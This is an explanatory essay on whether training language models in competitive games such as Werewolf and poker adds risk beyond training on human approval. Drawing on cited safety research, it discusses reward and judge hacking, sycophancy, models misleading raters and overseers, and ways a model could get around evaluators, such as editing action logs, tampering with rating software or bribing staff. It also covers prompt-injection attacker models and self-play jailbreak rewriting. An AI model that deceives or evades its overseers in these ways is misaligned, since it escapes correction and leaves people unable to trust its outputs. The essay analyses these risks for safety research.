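# Does competitive training add risk when language models are already trained on human approval?

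## Approval training, competitive training and the question of added risk

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of human writing. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that can continue a passage but often fails to answer a plain question. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an output, a scoring procedure gives the output a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

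In approval training, the reward is a judgement of the model's output by a person, or by a model standing in for one. A verifiable reward comes from a fixed rule, such as whether a program passes its tests or which side won a game. In competitive training, the model plays against other players, and one player's gain is wholly or partly another's loss. Approval training has shaped chat assistants since before ChatGPT. Competitive training of language models is newer and less common, and it may or may not make a model more dangerous than approval training already has. On one view it adds little risk, because approval training already teaches a model to predict how people will judge its output. On another view it adds risk because it rewards a model for gaining from other players' false beliefs. Before either kind of training, a model that can predict human writing already knows a good deal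 about how people think, argue and deceive.

### How approval training works

The most common form of approval training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model, and optimizing the policy. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs.

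To collect feedback, developers have the model write two or more answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. They then fit a reward model, a second network that predicts how a person would score an answer. The usual method assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

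Here x is the prompt and r is the reward model's score. If two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

In the last step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm solves

maximize over π: E[ r(x, y) ]

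where π is the policy, x is a prompt from the training set, y is the answer that π writes to x, r(x, y) is the score of that answer, and E is the average over many prompts and answers. In practice developers subtract a penalty, β · KL(π ‖ π₀). KL is a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model π₀, and β sets how much that distance costs. The penalty is there because r is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy that chases it without restraint finds answers that score well for bad reasons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the size of an early recipe, OpenAI's InstructGPT: roughly 10,000 examples of good answers to imitate, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

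Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model instead. An LLM judge receives instructions, a prompt and one or more answers, and returns a verdict or a score. Sometimes it works from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for that prompt. Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between the two is that human ratings are noisy but have little bias, while model ratings are consistent but pass systematic errors on to the model trained on them.

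Either way, the reward measures approval, which an answer can win without deserving it. Judge hacking means raising the evaluator's score without raising the quality that the score is meant to measure. Casper and colleagues class this among the fundamental limits of RLHF, because people can be misled and a policy gains whenever it misleads them in its favor. The objective E[r(x, y)] does not distinguish a correct answer from an incorrect one that r scores just as highly.

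### Competitive training in one game

Werewolf is a party game that researchers now use to train language models. Each player is secretly assigned a role, either as one of a few werewolves, who know one another, or as a villager, who does not know whom to trust. At night the werewolves remove a villager. During the day all the players talk, accuse, defend and vote to remove a suspect. The villagers win by voting out the werewolves, and the werewolves win by staying hidden long enough. Every move that matters is speech or a vote, but the result is beyond dispute because a program tracks the roles and declares the winner.

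He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained small open models on Werewolf and two similar games with four to six players. In their main setup, the model in training holds one seat, frozen copies of an earlier version play its teammates, and Google's larger Gemma-3-27B plays the opposing side. At each update, the training program draws 36 starting positions and plays each eight times. It compares each game's result with those of the other seven from the same position, then gives every turn the model took in that game equal credit for a better result or equal blame for a worse one. So if the model wins as a werewolf after a shrewd vote and a successful lie, the update makes both more likely.

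The objective resembles that of approval training, with one addition:

maximize over π: E[ R(τ) ], with τ produced by π and π′ together

Here τ is the whole course of a game, R(τ) is the result for the model's side (for example, +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw), and π′ is the policy of the other players. Whether a move is good now depends on π′. In standard RLHF, the model answers a prompt once, and its answer has no effect on the next prompt. In Werewolf, an accusation changes what the other players say, and the model then has to respond to them.

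In self-play, a model trains by playing with or against copies of itself. In a two-player game where one player's win is the other's loss, their results always add up to zero, so the average can never improve. The algorithm therefore treats each player in turn as the learner and holds the opponent's moves fixed.

Competition also comes in degrees. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) uses a negotiation game in which two players divide books, hats and balls. Each player has different, private values for the items. If X is a player's own score and Y the other's, each player's reward is X + λY. At λ = 1 both players are rewarded for their combined score, at λ = 0 each is rewarded only for its own, and at λ = −1 a point for one player is a loss for the other. Only λ changes between cooperative and strictly competitive training, while the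 dialogue, items and rules stay the same.

Competitive training of the Werewolf kind differs from approval training in two ways at once, since it adds an opponent and also replaces a judgement with a rule. The two changes can occur separately:

| | No opponent | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **A person or a model scores the output** | RLHF; training with LLM judges | An attacker model against a defender model, with a safety classifier as referee |
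| **A fixed rule scores the output** | Mathematics with known answers; code with tests | Werewolf, poker, Tic-Tac-Toe |

### How far developers use it

Researchers have long used self-play to train game-playing programs, from backgammon in the 1990s to AlphaGo. By 2024 they were also trying it on language models, and in 2025 and 2026 they used self-play and other competitive training for three purposes.

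The first is reasoning, where the game is only a means. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the advantages: a game engine computes the reward, play generates unlimited data, and an opponent that shares the model's weights improves along with it. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had single models play both sides of Tic-Tac-Toe, a three-card form of poker and a simple negotiation game, then tested them on mathematics and science questions. The models had about four to eight billion parameters and were trained on eight graphics processors. Such projects had between one and six hand-written games, and the supply of games soon limited this work. *GAMESMITH* has a language model write new ones, which gave 26 additional games and 336 checked variants in all.

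A second group of researchers aims to teach models social skill itself. The usual training for social ability relies on LLM judges, which are expensive, noisy and open to hacking, so He and colleagues used games instead. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, worked with hidden-role games including Werewolf and Avalon. They found that wins and losses alone were an unreliable training signal, so they also rewarded particular abilities directly, including steering other players' votes.

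Competitive training has demonstrably reached commercial products in safety work. OpenAI's GPT-Red is a model that attacks other models by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, email or file so that an AI agent follows them instead of its user's. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the attacker trained alongside a varied set of defender models. It earned reward for causing a failure, and the defenders earned reward for resisting and finishing their original task. The run used as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs, and OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its precursors in training every production model since GPT-5.3. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to find weaknesses in its Atlas browser agent. So far GPT-Red has had less practice with attacks that take several turns of conversation, which the accompanying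 paper, *GPT-Red* (2026), lists as an area for expansion.

The design of competitive training determines which model ends up with the attacker's skills. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from its released models, and GPT-5.6 was exposed to GPT-Red's attacks only after GPT-Red had finished training. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model in both roles. The model rewrites a harmful request to get past safeguards, or a harmless one to look harmful, and then answers it as the defender. A safety classifier or reward model decides which role won. The resulting model is safer, but it has also practiced attacking.

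It is unknown how much competitive training developers use to build the general abilities of leading models. The recipes that Lambert describes for InstructGPT, Tülu 3 and DeepSeek R1 contain imitation of good answers, approval training and verifiable rewards in various orders, but none has a stage where the model plays against an opponent. He adds that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details.

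### Evaluators, opponents and overseers

The evaluator scores the model's outputs during training. It may be a hired rater, a reward model, an LLM judge or the program that runs a Werewolf game. The overseers are the people responsible for checking and correcting the model, in training and in use. One person can be both, but the roles are usually separate. A rater may be a contractor paid per comparison, while the overseers are the developer's staff who read test results and decide whether to release, retrain or withdraw the model. A model that fools a rater collects reward it did not earn, but most worries about dangerous models concern the overseers, because a model that fools them can escape correction.

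Evaluator modeling means predicting how an evaluator will judge an output. For example, a model does this when it writes confidently because it has learned that raters like confident answers. Opponent modeling means inferring what another player believes, wants or will do. It can be quite simple, as in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), where a language model imitates the other side of a negotiation from the record of earlier rounds and the negotiating model plans against that imitation. Winning is poor evidence of opponent modeling, since a fixed habit may happen to beat a particular opponent. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) therefore also has a model write down, before it acts, its estimate of the opponent's strategy, the move it expects next and its own best reply.

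Belief exploitation means choosing actions because they cause, or profit from, another party's false or incomplete beliefs. A villager who infers from the voting record that a player is a werewolf has modeled an opponent. A werewolf exploits beliefs by claiming to be a villager with special knowledge and so getting an innocent player removed, or by keeping quiet while the villagers convince themselves that the wrong player is a werewolf. Zhang and colleagues draw a similar line between "social reading", which is inferring hidden states from behavior, and "social influence", which is shaping other players' beliefs and decisions. Influence is broader than exploitation because it includes changing votes by presenting true evidence.

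Belief exploitation can occur without an opponent, because an answer that earns a high score by giving the rater a false belief meets the definition. In Werewolf, however, the evaluator is a program with no beliefs, so any exploitation can only target the other players' beliefs.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk of a model trained with a given method minus the risk of the same model trained without it. For competitive training:

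marginal risk = R(model with competitive training) − R(same model without it)

R is expected harm. Nobody can measure it directly for this kind of danger, so experiments have to use a substitute, such as how often a model misleads people in test situations.

In other areas of AI risk, the baseline is usually a world without the model in question. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for example, estimates the risk of an event such as a cyberattack without language models, and then how much they add. It makes an exception for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because these have no such baseline. The same exception applies when a model misleads its overseers, so the risk from competitive training has to be compared with the risk from another trained model, and the result depends on which model is chosen.

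Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with pretraining alone has risk 1. Approval training raises it to 5, competitive training without approval training raises it to 6, and both together raise it to 7. Competition then adds 5 to the pretrained model but only 2 to the approval-trained one. The difference of 3 is overlap, meaning risk that either method would have produced without the other. People who disagree about whether competition adds much risk disagree about whether this overlap is nearly all of competition's effect or only a small part of it. A similar question arises in the debate over releasing model weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the added risk as minimal when a release only repeats abilities that are already easy to get elsewhere, but acknowledges that most evaluations do not systematically compare models against such baselines.

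Comparing a competitively trained model with the approval-trained model still mixes the effect of the opponent with the effect of extra training. Extra reinforcement learning of any kind may make a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm. If competitive training raised the risk from 5 to 7, but an equal amount of extra training on mathematics would have raised it to 6, the opponent accounts for only 1 of the 2 points. Isolating the opponent's effect requires a comparison model with the same approval training and the same amount of further training, but no opponent.

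Games can also replace approval training instead of adding to it, as He and colleagues propose for social skills. The relevant difference is then 6 minus 5, and with other numbers it could be negative, for instance if the game replaced an LLM judge that was easy to hack.

Published experiments start from different models. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained both pretrained models and models that had also been post-trained, while He and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B. For a company deciding whether to add games to a chat assistant's training, the useful baseline is an assistant already trained on human approval, because the company would otherwise release that model.

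## The case that competitive training adds little

People who expect competitive training to add little risk base their argument on what approval training has already done to the model. The argument has four premises.

1. Approval training rewards a model for predicting its evaluators, because an answer scores well when it fits what the evaluator believes and likes.
2. Competitive training draws on the same ability. Guessing what another player believes is the same sort of inference as guessing how a rater will react.
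3. That ability is already well developed before a developer adds any games, thanks to pretraining on human writing and to approval training itself.
4. Approval training practices the ability on the overseers or their stand-ins, such as raters and reward models. Games practice it on other players.

It follows that competitive training adds little to the risk of a model misleading its overseers. In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, the risk was 5 after approval training and 7 after both kinds of training. On this argument, the risk after both should be barely above 5.

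No single author makes the whole argument. The claim about what approval training rewards comes from Casper and colleagues and from Ajeya Cotra, who writes about risks from advanced AI. Much of the claim about overseers also comes from Cotra. They were warning about approval training, and none of them concluded that competition is harmless. Anyone defending the argument has to add that games use the same ability approval training rewards, and that models have little of it left to learn.

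The second and fourth premises seem to conflict, because if the ability really is the same, practice on Werewolf players should also help a model deal with overseers. But the argument can work whether skill at reading others is general or specific to whoever the model is dealing with. If the skill is general, games can add only what earlier training left unlearned, so the conclusion depends on the ability already being near its limit. If it is specific, games may teach a great deal about Werewolf players and hardly anything about overseers, so the conclusion depends on little of the skill carrying over from players to overseers.

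### Playing the training game

Ajeya Cotra gives the fullest defense of the claim about approval training in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She considers what would happen if a company scaled up roughly the methods of the day to train one powerful model on many difficult tasks, using human feedback and other measures of performance. She expects this model, called Alex in the essay's *Appendices*, to end up "playing the training game", meaning that training would push it to "appear honest, helpful, and harmless" while acting otherwise wherever that earns more reward and nobody will notice.

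Much of the argument is about fixes Magma might try. It could vary its evaluators so that their errors cancel out, for example by having a Democrat talk to Alex and a Republican score the conversation. Cotra replies that Alex could pick up cues about who was likely to be scoring and guess that person's knowledge, politics and biases. Some tactics, such as flattery, work on almost everyone. Magma could also ask Alex to justify its claims. That helps in mathematics, where a proof is easy to check, but in economics or policy the evaluators must judge softer arguments, and the most persuasive argument may not be the most correct. Each fix changes which behavior earns the most reward, but she thinks none makes honesty the best strategy every time.

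Her condition about detection can be put as a simple inequality. Let d be the chance that the evaluator notices a misleading answer, g the extra reward if nobody notices, and c the reward lost if somebody does. Misleading the evaluator pays when

(1 − d) · g > d · c

If a misleading answer gains the model 1 point when the rater misses the deception and loses it 4 when the rater notices, misleading the rater raises its expected score whenever the chance of being noticed is below 20%. A lie told by a werewolf in the game Werewolf has much the same structure, except that the villagers do the noticing and the model stands to win or lose the game. This is probably the best reason to think that approval training and competitive training draw on one ability, since in both the model has to estimate the chance of being noticed from what it knows about somebody else's mind.

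Casper and colleagues give reasons to think d is often low. They cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which people checked machine-written summaries and missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. For errors like these, d is below one half, so a model gains on average from a misleading summary whenever the penalty for getting caught is no larger than the gain from going undetected. They also warn that models "pandering to evaluators' biases" can make matters worse when the evaluators hold harmful opinions.

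*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a position paper that Richard Ngo co-wrote, predicts something similar for future general-purpose systems that developers pretrain and then fine-tune with RLHF. It predicts that these systems will knowingly hack their rewards once the reward departs from what the developers want and the model understands its own situation, including that it is in training. This is a hypothesis supported by arguments, but it shows that one can expect trouble from approval training without assuming any competition.

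Relying on these authors has two problems. First, Casper and colleagues say that pandering, which researchers call sycophancy, also appears in pretrained models. They say RLHF has not cured it and sometimes makes it worse, but how much of it RLHF causes "remains unclear". This counts against the claim that approval training taught the ability, though it fits the claim that the ability was already there. Second, Cotra's imagined training run contains more than approval training. Her list of tasks includes game play alongside software development and forecasting, and some of the rewards are automated. Her conclusion is about the whole mixture, so it cannot show how dangerous the model would be without the games.

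### Whom the model practices on

Even if games improve a model's ability to read others, a defender can still argue that they train it on the wrong people. Approval training is where the model learns what gets past people like its overseers. Casper and colleagues note that in its early data collection, OpenAI selected raters partly for their agreement with its own researchers' judgements. A model that learns to please those raters is therefore indirectly learning to please the researchers.

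Cotra's *Appendices* argue that better evaluators would not remove this problem. Imagine that Alex talks to third graders while sixth graders score its honesty, then talks to sixth graders while ninth graders score it, and so on. Magma hopes that Alex learns always to expect a better-informed judge and therefore always to be honest. But Magma will eventually run out of better-informed people. Alex can do best by acting as if the most informed available evaluators were always watching, and by misleading even them when it can. Cotra compares this to a medieval Church that trains Alex using only its most brilliant scholars, whose shared errors Alex could still exploit. If she is right, approval training gives a model practice at misleading the most capable overseers available, which no Werewolf game does.

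She also describes ways a model could get around its evaluators, such as editing the log of its actions before anyone reviews it, altering the software that records ratings, or bribing an employee. She treats these as more speculative than exploiting people's biases, since evaluators would find them alarming and might respond with a large penalty or wider retraining. The contrast with games is weaker here, because a program that scores a game also runs on a server, and a model could in principle tamper with that too.

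The contrast between practicing on other players and practicing on evaluators does not hold at all in debate, a proposed safety method in which two models argue opposite sides and a person decides who argued better. Each model tries to win over the judge, who is an evaluator and perhaps an overseer as well. According to the *Appendices*, Cotra knew of only one systematic experiment on debate in 2022. It used humans in place of models, and its conclusion was that dishonest debaters often have a winning strategy. So the claim that games give models practice on other players applies to Werewolf, poker and other games decided by a fixed rule, but not to competition for a human judge's approval.

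### Honesty among competitors

Another defense of competitive training is that competition might also teach honesty. In 2021 Ngo suggested that competition between humans drove the evolution of traits such as deception and manipulation, and that a system trained only to answer questions might be safer. One reader replied that honesty arose the same way. The reader was therefore unsure whether a system that earns reward from watching humans would be more or less likely to deceive, but leaned towards optimism.

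Another reader objected that honesty evolved in groups, where individuals benefited from ways to make honest commitments or to put liars at a disadvantage. The reader argued that a model training alone against a more or less fixed set of humans faces no such pressure, so deception would almost certainly do better than honesty. The first reader replied that this supported the original point, since training with many agents might supply that pressure. The two then discussed whether models that learned honesty this way would be honest only with one another.

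The objector illustrated the evolutionary point with a calculation by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. A person with a rare gene for rescuing drowning children has a one in ten chance of dying in each rescue. The rescuer's own child has an even chance of carrying the gene too, so on average ten rescues save five copies and lose one. For a first cousin the benefit is very slight. The same arithmetic appears in the negotiation game of Liao, Tomlin and Klein, where λ is the weight on the other player's score. A rescue that lowers the rescuer's score by 0.1 and raises the other player's by 1 is worthwhile when λ is above 0.1, but never when λ is 0 or −1.

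This matters because developers mostly use games near the competitive end. Poker gives players no reason to be honest with their opponents. In Werewolf the villagers share a result, so a villager gains from telling other villagers the truth, but each game is scored separately, and a player caught lying in one game suffers no penalty in the next. The evolutionary reply therefore works better for cooperative or repeated games than for the ones described so far. It also supports a different conclusion from the four premises, because if competition can teach honesty, its marginal risk might be small, or even negative, for a reason unrelated to what approval training has already taught.

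### A weak and a strong version

People who say that approval training "already does this" may mean only that it teaches a model to predict how evaluators will respond. Or they may be making the stronger claim that it already teaches the model to exploit evaluators' beliefs.

The weak version is much easier to accept, but it does not answer people who think that competition adds a new kind of risk. They can grant that a chat assistant predicts its raters very well, just as a good teacher predicts what students will misunderstand and uses this to explain things clearly. They worry that games reward using such predictions against someone, and a model can predict people without having the habit of exploiting them. To show that competition adds little, a defender has to show that approval training also teaches models to exploit people.

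Cotra makes the strong kind of claim, and so do Casper and colleagues when they point out that a policy gains by misleading its raters. One of their examples shows that a policy can exploit raters without much prediction. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) reported on a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to grasp an object in three-dimensional space, while the raters saw only flat images. The hand learned to move into the line of sight between the viewer and the object instead of toward the object, and the raters could not tell the difference. Training rewarded this false impression, and the hand could exploit the raters' limited view without any model of what a rater was. A werewolf, by contrast, has to work out whom the villagers suspect and choose a lie to suit.

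The strong version has some support, but the support concerns what approval training rewards. Experiments on approval-trained models are needed to show whether chat models actually learn to exploit their evaluators, and how often.

### Has the ability reached a ceiling?

Even if the strong version is true, it does not yet follow that competitive training adds little. A model that approval training has already rewarded for exploitation may still get better at it, just as someone who has played chess for a year will still improve with a coach.

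The reasoning behind the strong version counts against its conclusion. Cotra assumes by default that reinforcement learning brings out the abilities it rewards. In the *Appendices*, she says that before changing her mind she would want to see researchers correctly predict exceptions many times. They would show that a model has some ability, such as recognizing red, and design a reward that favors using it, then correctly predict that the model will do something else instead, such as approaching purple objects. Anyone who shares her default should also expect Werewolf to bring out deception, because Werewolf rewards it. Expecting little from Werewolf requires the further claim that approval training has left almost nothing to improve.

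The sources give little reason to believe that approval training has already brought models to a ceiling beyond which competitive training adds no risk. In 2022 Cotra thought that existing models lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the training game, which puts the models of that year well below any ceiling. Casper and colleagues report that sycophancy can worsen as models get larger, so a limit reached by one model may not hold for the next. Cotra also warns that more varied training could make matters worse. In a narrow range of tasks, a model can do well with simple habits such as "do something basically reasonable". When many tasks are strange or tricky, it may do better to work out afresh how to get the most reward in each, and training would strengthen its creative planning. Adding games to a chat assistant's training adds this kind of variety, so anyone who uses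 Cotra's account of approval training to argue that competition adds little must also address this warning.

Evidence for a ceiling would need to look something like this:

- As approval training continues, the model's success at misleading people or other models rises and then levels off, including on situations that it did not meet in training.
- The test leaves room for improvement. If skilled human deceivers score well above the model, a flat curve shows only that approval training has stopped helping.
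- A short period of training aimed directly at deception produces little gain. A large gain would mean that the ability was there, or easy to acquire, and that approval training had not brought it out.
- The plateau holds for several kinds of target, including raters, other players and better-informed overseers.

The third item separates what a model can do from what it usually does. An approval-trained model might be quite good at misleading people but rarely do it because its evaluators often catch it. Games might then make the model deceive more often without making it better at deceiving, and a test of skill alone would miss the change. Games could also teach the model new skill that it uses only when playing.

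Many of the games experiments are also limited by their use of small models, with a few billion parameters. Cotra is wary of drawing conclusions about powerful systems from weaker ones. She compares it to aliens experimenting on mice to find out whether humans, due to land on their planet in ten years, will conquer them. She thinks small models are more informative than the mice, though not by as much as most machine learning researchers seem to assume. Size matters most when a small model stops improving at deception, because a larger one might keep improving. If a small approval-trained model improved a great deal after playing games, that would already refute the claim that approval training leaves nothing to learn, at least for models of that size.

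## The case that competitive training adds a new kind of risk

People who worry about competitive training can accept that approval training has already made models good at reading their evaluators. They fear that competing against others rewards behavior no designer asked for, and that some of this behavior will last after the competition ends. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in two essays that predate ChatGPT, *Multi-agent safety* (2020) and *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021).

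### Pressures from the other players

Ngo writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Training one would take a long series of tasks that get harder as the system improves, and designing such a series by hand may be very difficult. Self-play provides one automatically in Go, because a system that plays against a copy of itself always faces an opponent about as good as it is. Ngo thinks AI systems might learn general skills the same way if researchers put many agents into a rich simulated world.

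He imagines agents that compete for virtual food because they earn reward for gathering it. To get more, they might work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions. The agents are rewarded only for food, so much of the pressure to learn these things comes from the other agents. Werewolf shows this on a small scale. The reward for winning is always +1, yet the skill a model learns as a werewolf depends on the villagers it plays against. It can beat gullible villagers with a flat denial, but it needs a false story that stays consistent for several days to beat villagers who compare every speech with the voting record.

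Ngo points out that in a simulated world it is often unclear which behavior counts as bad and should be penalized. In the game Werewolf, lying is a normal part of playing a werewolf well, so penalizing it would spoil the game.

The 2021 essay applies this to deception, which Ngo thinks humans may have developed by competing with one another. He lists it with manipulation and hunger for power among the human "skills and motivations" that would be dangerous in an AGI. He says he does not believe all eight of his claims as stated. The one he singles out for doubt is about catastrophes caused by many well-behaved AIs interacting after release, so his doubts are not mainly about the claims on training. Still, he supports the claim about deception with human history, not experiments.

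Ngo also notes at the start of the 2020 essay that much of his argument would apply to a single agent in a complex environment, which could play the same role as other agents. A model trained alone on long, open-ended computer tasks might therefore pick up unwanted motives too. Some of the danger that Ngo attributes to multi-agent training may come from the complexity of the environment and would remain without opponents, so it wouldn't count toward the risk that competition adds.

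### Ability and disposition

"Skills and motivations" are two different things. An ability is what a model can do when it tries, and a disposition is what it tends to do when it has the choice. If p is the share of suitable occasions on which a model tries to mislead somebody, and s is the share of those attempts that succeed, then

rate of successful deception = p × s

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an approval-trained model tries to mislead people 2% of the time and succeeds in half of those attempts, so it misleads them 1% of the time. If competitive games raise its success rate to 60%, it misleads them 1.2% of the time. If the games instead make it try 10% of the time, it misleads them 5% of the time, even though it is no better at lying. A limit on how well models can lie would therefore not settle whether competitive training adds risk.

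Ngo claims both kinds of change, but the conclusion of his 2020 essay rests mainly on disposition. The danger he describes is an agent with the wrong "core motivations", however skilled it is.

### Selection pressures and the evidence for them

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a more systematic account. It has more than forty authors, who caution that authorship does not mean agreement with every claim. They also acknowledge that they say little about the benefits of systems with many agents, so the report catalogs possible harms without weighing them against benefits.

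Hammond and colleagues describe a selection pressure as a force that determines which traits spread and which disappear. For today's AI systems, the main one is gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers a little at a time to improve its training score. Developers and users add another when they drop models that perform badly. Hammond and colleagues treat dispositions and abilities separately but allow that one can lead to the other. For instance, an agent might become more deceptive only once it can deceive reliably.

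They say it is plausible that evolution selected for dispositions such as vengefulness, selfishness, dishonesty and spite towards outsiders, and that training could select for them too. They say this might happen if training rewards agents for doing better than others, or if the agents' goals directly conflict, as when several want the same limited resource. Werewolf and poker meet both conditions. They cite evidence mostly from evolutionary biology and game theory, which makes the idea reasonable but doesn't show that it happens in language models.

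The evidence on abilities is more direct. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents playing hide-and-seek learned to use tools and to coordinate. In another, an agent learned to manipulate others through a shared communication channel when their interests partly conflicted with its own. In a third, an agent trained to maximize profit in a simulated market learned to distort a financial benchmark that other traders relied on. None of these agents was a chat assistant, and Hammond and colleagues do not report comparisons with similar training that lacked opponents.

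One of the biological papers they cite supports a somewhat different conclusion. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, model pairs of individuals who meet repeatedly. Helping costs c and gives the partner b. Some individuals are conditional cooperators, who try to help only those who help them. Honest defectors never help and do not hide it. Tactical deceivers never help either, but pay a cost d to conceal the fact. Cooperators help an honest defector by mistake in a share s of meetings, and they fail to see through a deceiver with probability q, so they help deceivers in a share q + s − qs. A deceiver who arrives among cooperators does better than they do when

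b(q + s − qs) − d > b − c

With b = 1.5, c = 0.5, s = 0.2 and q = 0.8, the left side is 1.26 − d and the right side is 1, so deception is favored if the concealment cost d is below 0.26. An honest defector in the same population has a payoff of only 0.3. Deceivers last only if cooperators get better at spotting them as they become common. Otherwise deceivers drive out the cooperators, and then honest defectors, who have no concealment cost, replace the deceivers. McNally and Jackson also compared 24 primate species and found more reports of deception among the more cooperative ones, but they warn that nearly all the reports are anecdotes.

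Cooperation can create a temptation to deceive, provided that the cooperators check on one another and sometimes miss cheating. A human rater who rewards good work but misses some faults is in much the same position as a conditional cooperator. The paper therefore gives about as much reason to worry about approval training as about games. It also makes cooperative games a less obvious remedy.

Another problem is that evidence from human evolution may apply better to the market in which models compete for users than to the training of one model. Hammond and colleagues themselves compare gradient descent on one model to the growth of a single organism, and the choices of developers, customers and regulators to evolution. On that comparison, a model learning Werewolf is more like a child growing up than a species evolving.

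Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition among companies and armed forces will favor AI agents that deceive others and gain power. His claim is about the agents' dispositions, and it would apply even to models that had never played a game. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that AI development is closer to breeding domestic animals than to natural selection, because people choose which systems to keep and can choose docile ones. They agree with Hendrycks only about a future in which AIs reproduce and compete without human supervision. A 2026 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, summarized by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, answers that breeders chose traits that left them in control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may erode control. Boudry, in *What Does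 AI Want?*, reports that the journal has since published his commentary and a short response to it.

The breeding comparison partly fits competitive training. A developer chooses the game and decides whether to release the result, but during training the reward strengthens whatever wins, including behavior the developer would never have picked. If the developer designs the game well, this can be an advantage. Hammond and colleagues suggest training agents in a series of environments where cooperation starts easy and gets harder, so that they learn both the habit and the skill of cooperating. Ngo also lists new safety techniques among the possible benefits of multi-agent training. *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (Jaques, 2025) reports that training an attacker and a defender against each other cut harmful outputs by 95%, while refusals rose by 5%. That result concerns resistance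 to attack, not honesty, but it counts against any general claim that competition makes models worse.

### What an opponent adds

Four features of competitive games could lead a model to learn something approval training does not teach, whether or not evolution is a good guide.

**The opponent adapts.** A reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains against it, so a trick that fools it once can keep working. An opponent that is also learning becomes more likely to notice a lie the more often the model uses it, until the lie stops working and the model has to find a new one. Hammond and colleagues regard this mutual adaptation as a source of unpredictable abilities. They also cite a study of spoofing, a way of misleading other traders about supply or demand, in which the tactic could change to evade better detectors but then worked less well. An arms race therefore does not necessarily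 produce better and better liars. Some competitive training has no adapting opponent, since He and colleagues trained their Werewolf players against a fixed one. Approval training can also involve some adaptation, when developers update the reward model with new human ratings.

**Information is hidden.** In the three-card poker that Liu, Yu and colleagues used, each player puts one chip in the pot and may bet one more. A player who bets with the lowest card loses if the opponent calls. If the opponent folds with probability f, this bluff earns 2f − (1 − f) chips on average, which is positive when f is above one third. The bluff is profitable only because the opponent can't see the card. Tic-Tac-Toe hides nothing, so it doesn't reward bluffing. Raters also lack information, as with the robotic hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Hammond and colleagues say that deception becomes attractive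 when hidden information is combined with differing interests. But a rater's and an assistant's interests often match, for example in getting a correct answer to an easy question.

**The other player's error earns reward in itself.** Liao and colleagues' negotiation game shows this. If a misleading remark lowers the other player's score by 2 points and leaves the speaker's unchanged, it earns nothing at λ = 0, where only the speaker's own score counts, but earns 2 at λ = −1. Under approval training, an evaluator's error helps the model only if it raises the score of the answer at hand. A rater's false belief can just as easily lower that score, and then training rewards the model for correcting it. Rewarding the other player's error is probably the most important of the four features for disposition, because it gives the model a reason to prefer that others be wrong. It doesn't always give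 the model a reason to lie, since a villager also benefits from a werewolf's mistakes and can do so by telling the truth.

**Competitive games can train a model to read a particular opponent during play.** In ordinary approval training, the model is scored after it writes an answer, so it learns what raters tend to like. In a game of several rounds, it can watch how its opponent bets or argues and change its plan before the game ends. That might teach a more general skill that would work on an overseer it had never met. But Hammond and colleagues note that cooperating with strangers requires the same skill, so an opponent is not essential. Games also don't always require it, since a learner that plays the same fixed model thousands of times can memorize that model's weaknesses without inferring anything during play.

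Whether these features amount to a different training target from evaluator modeling is a question for the formal comparison that follows.

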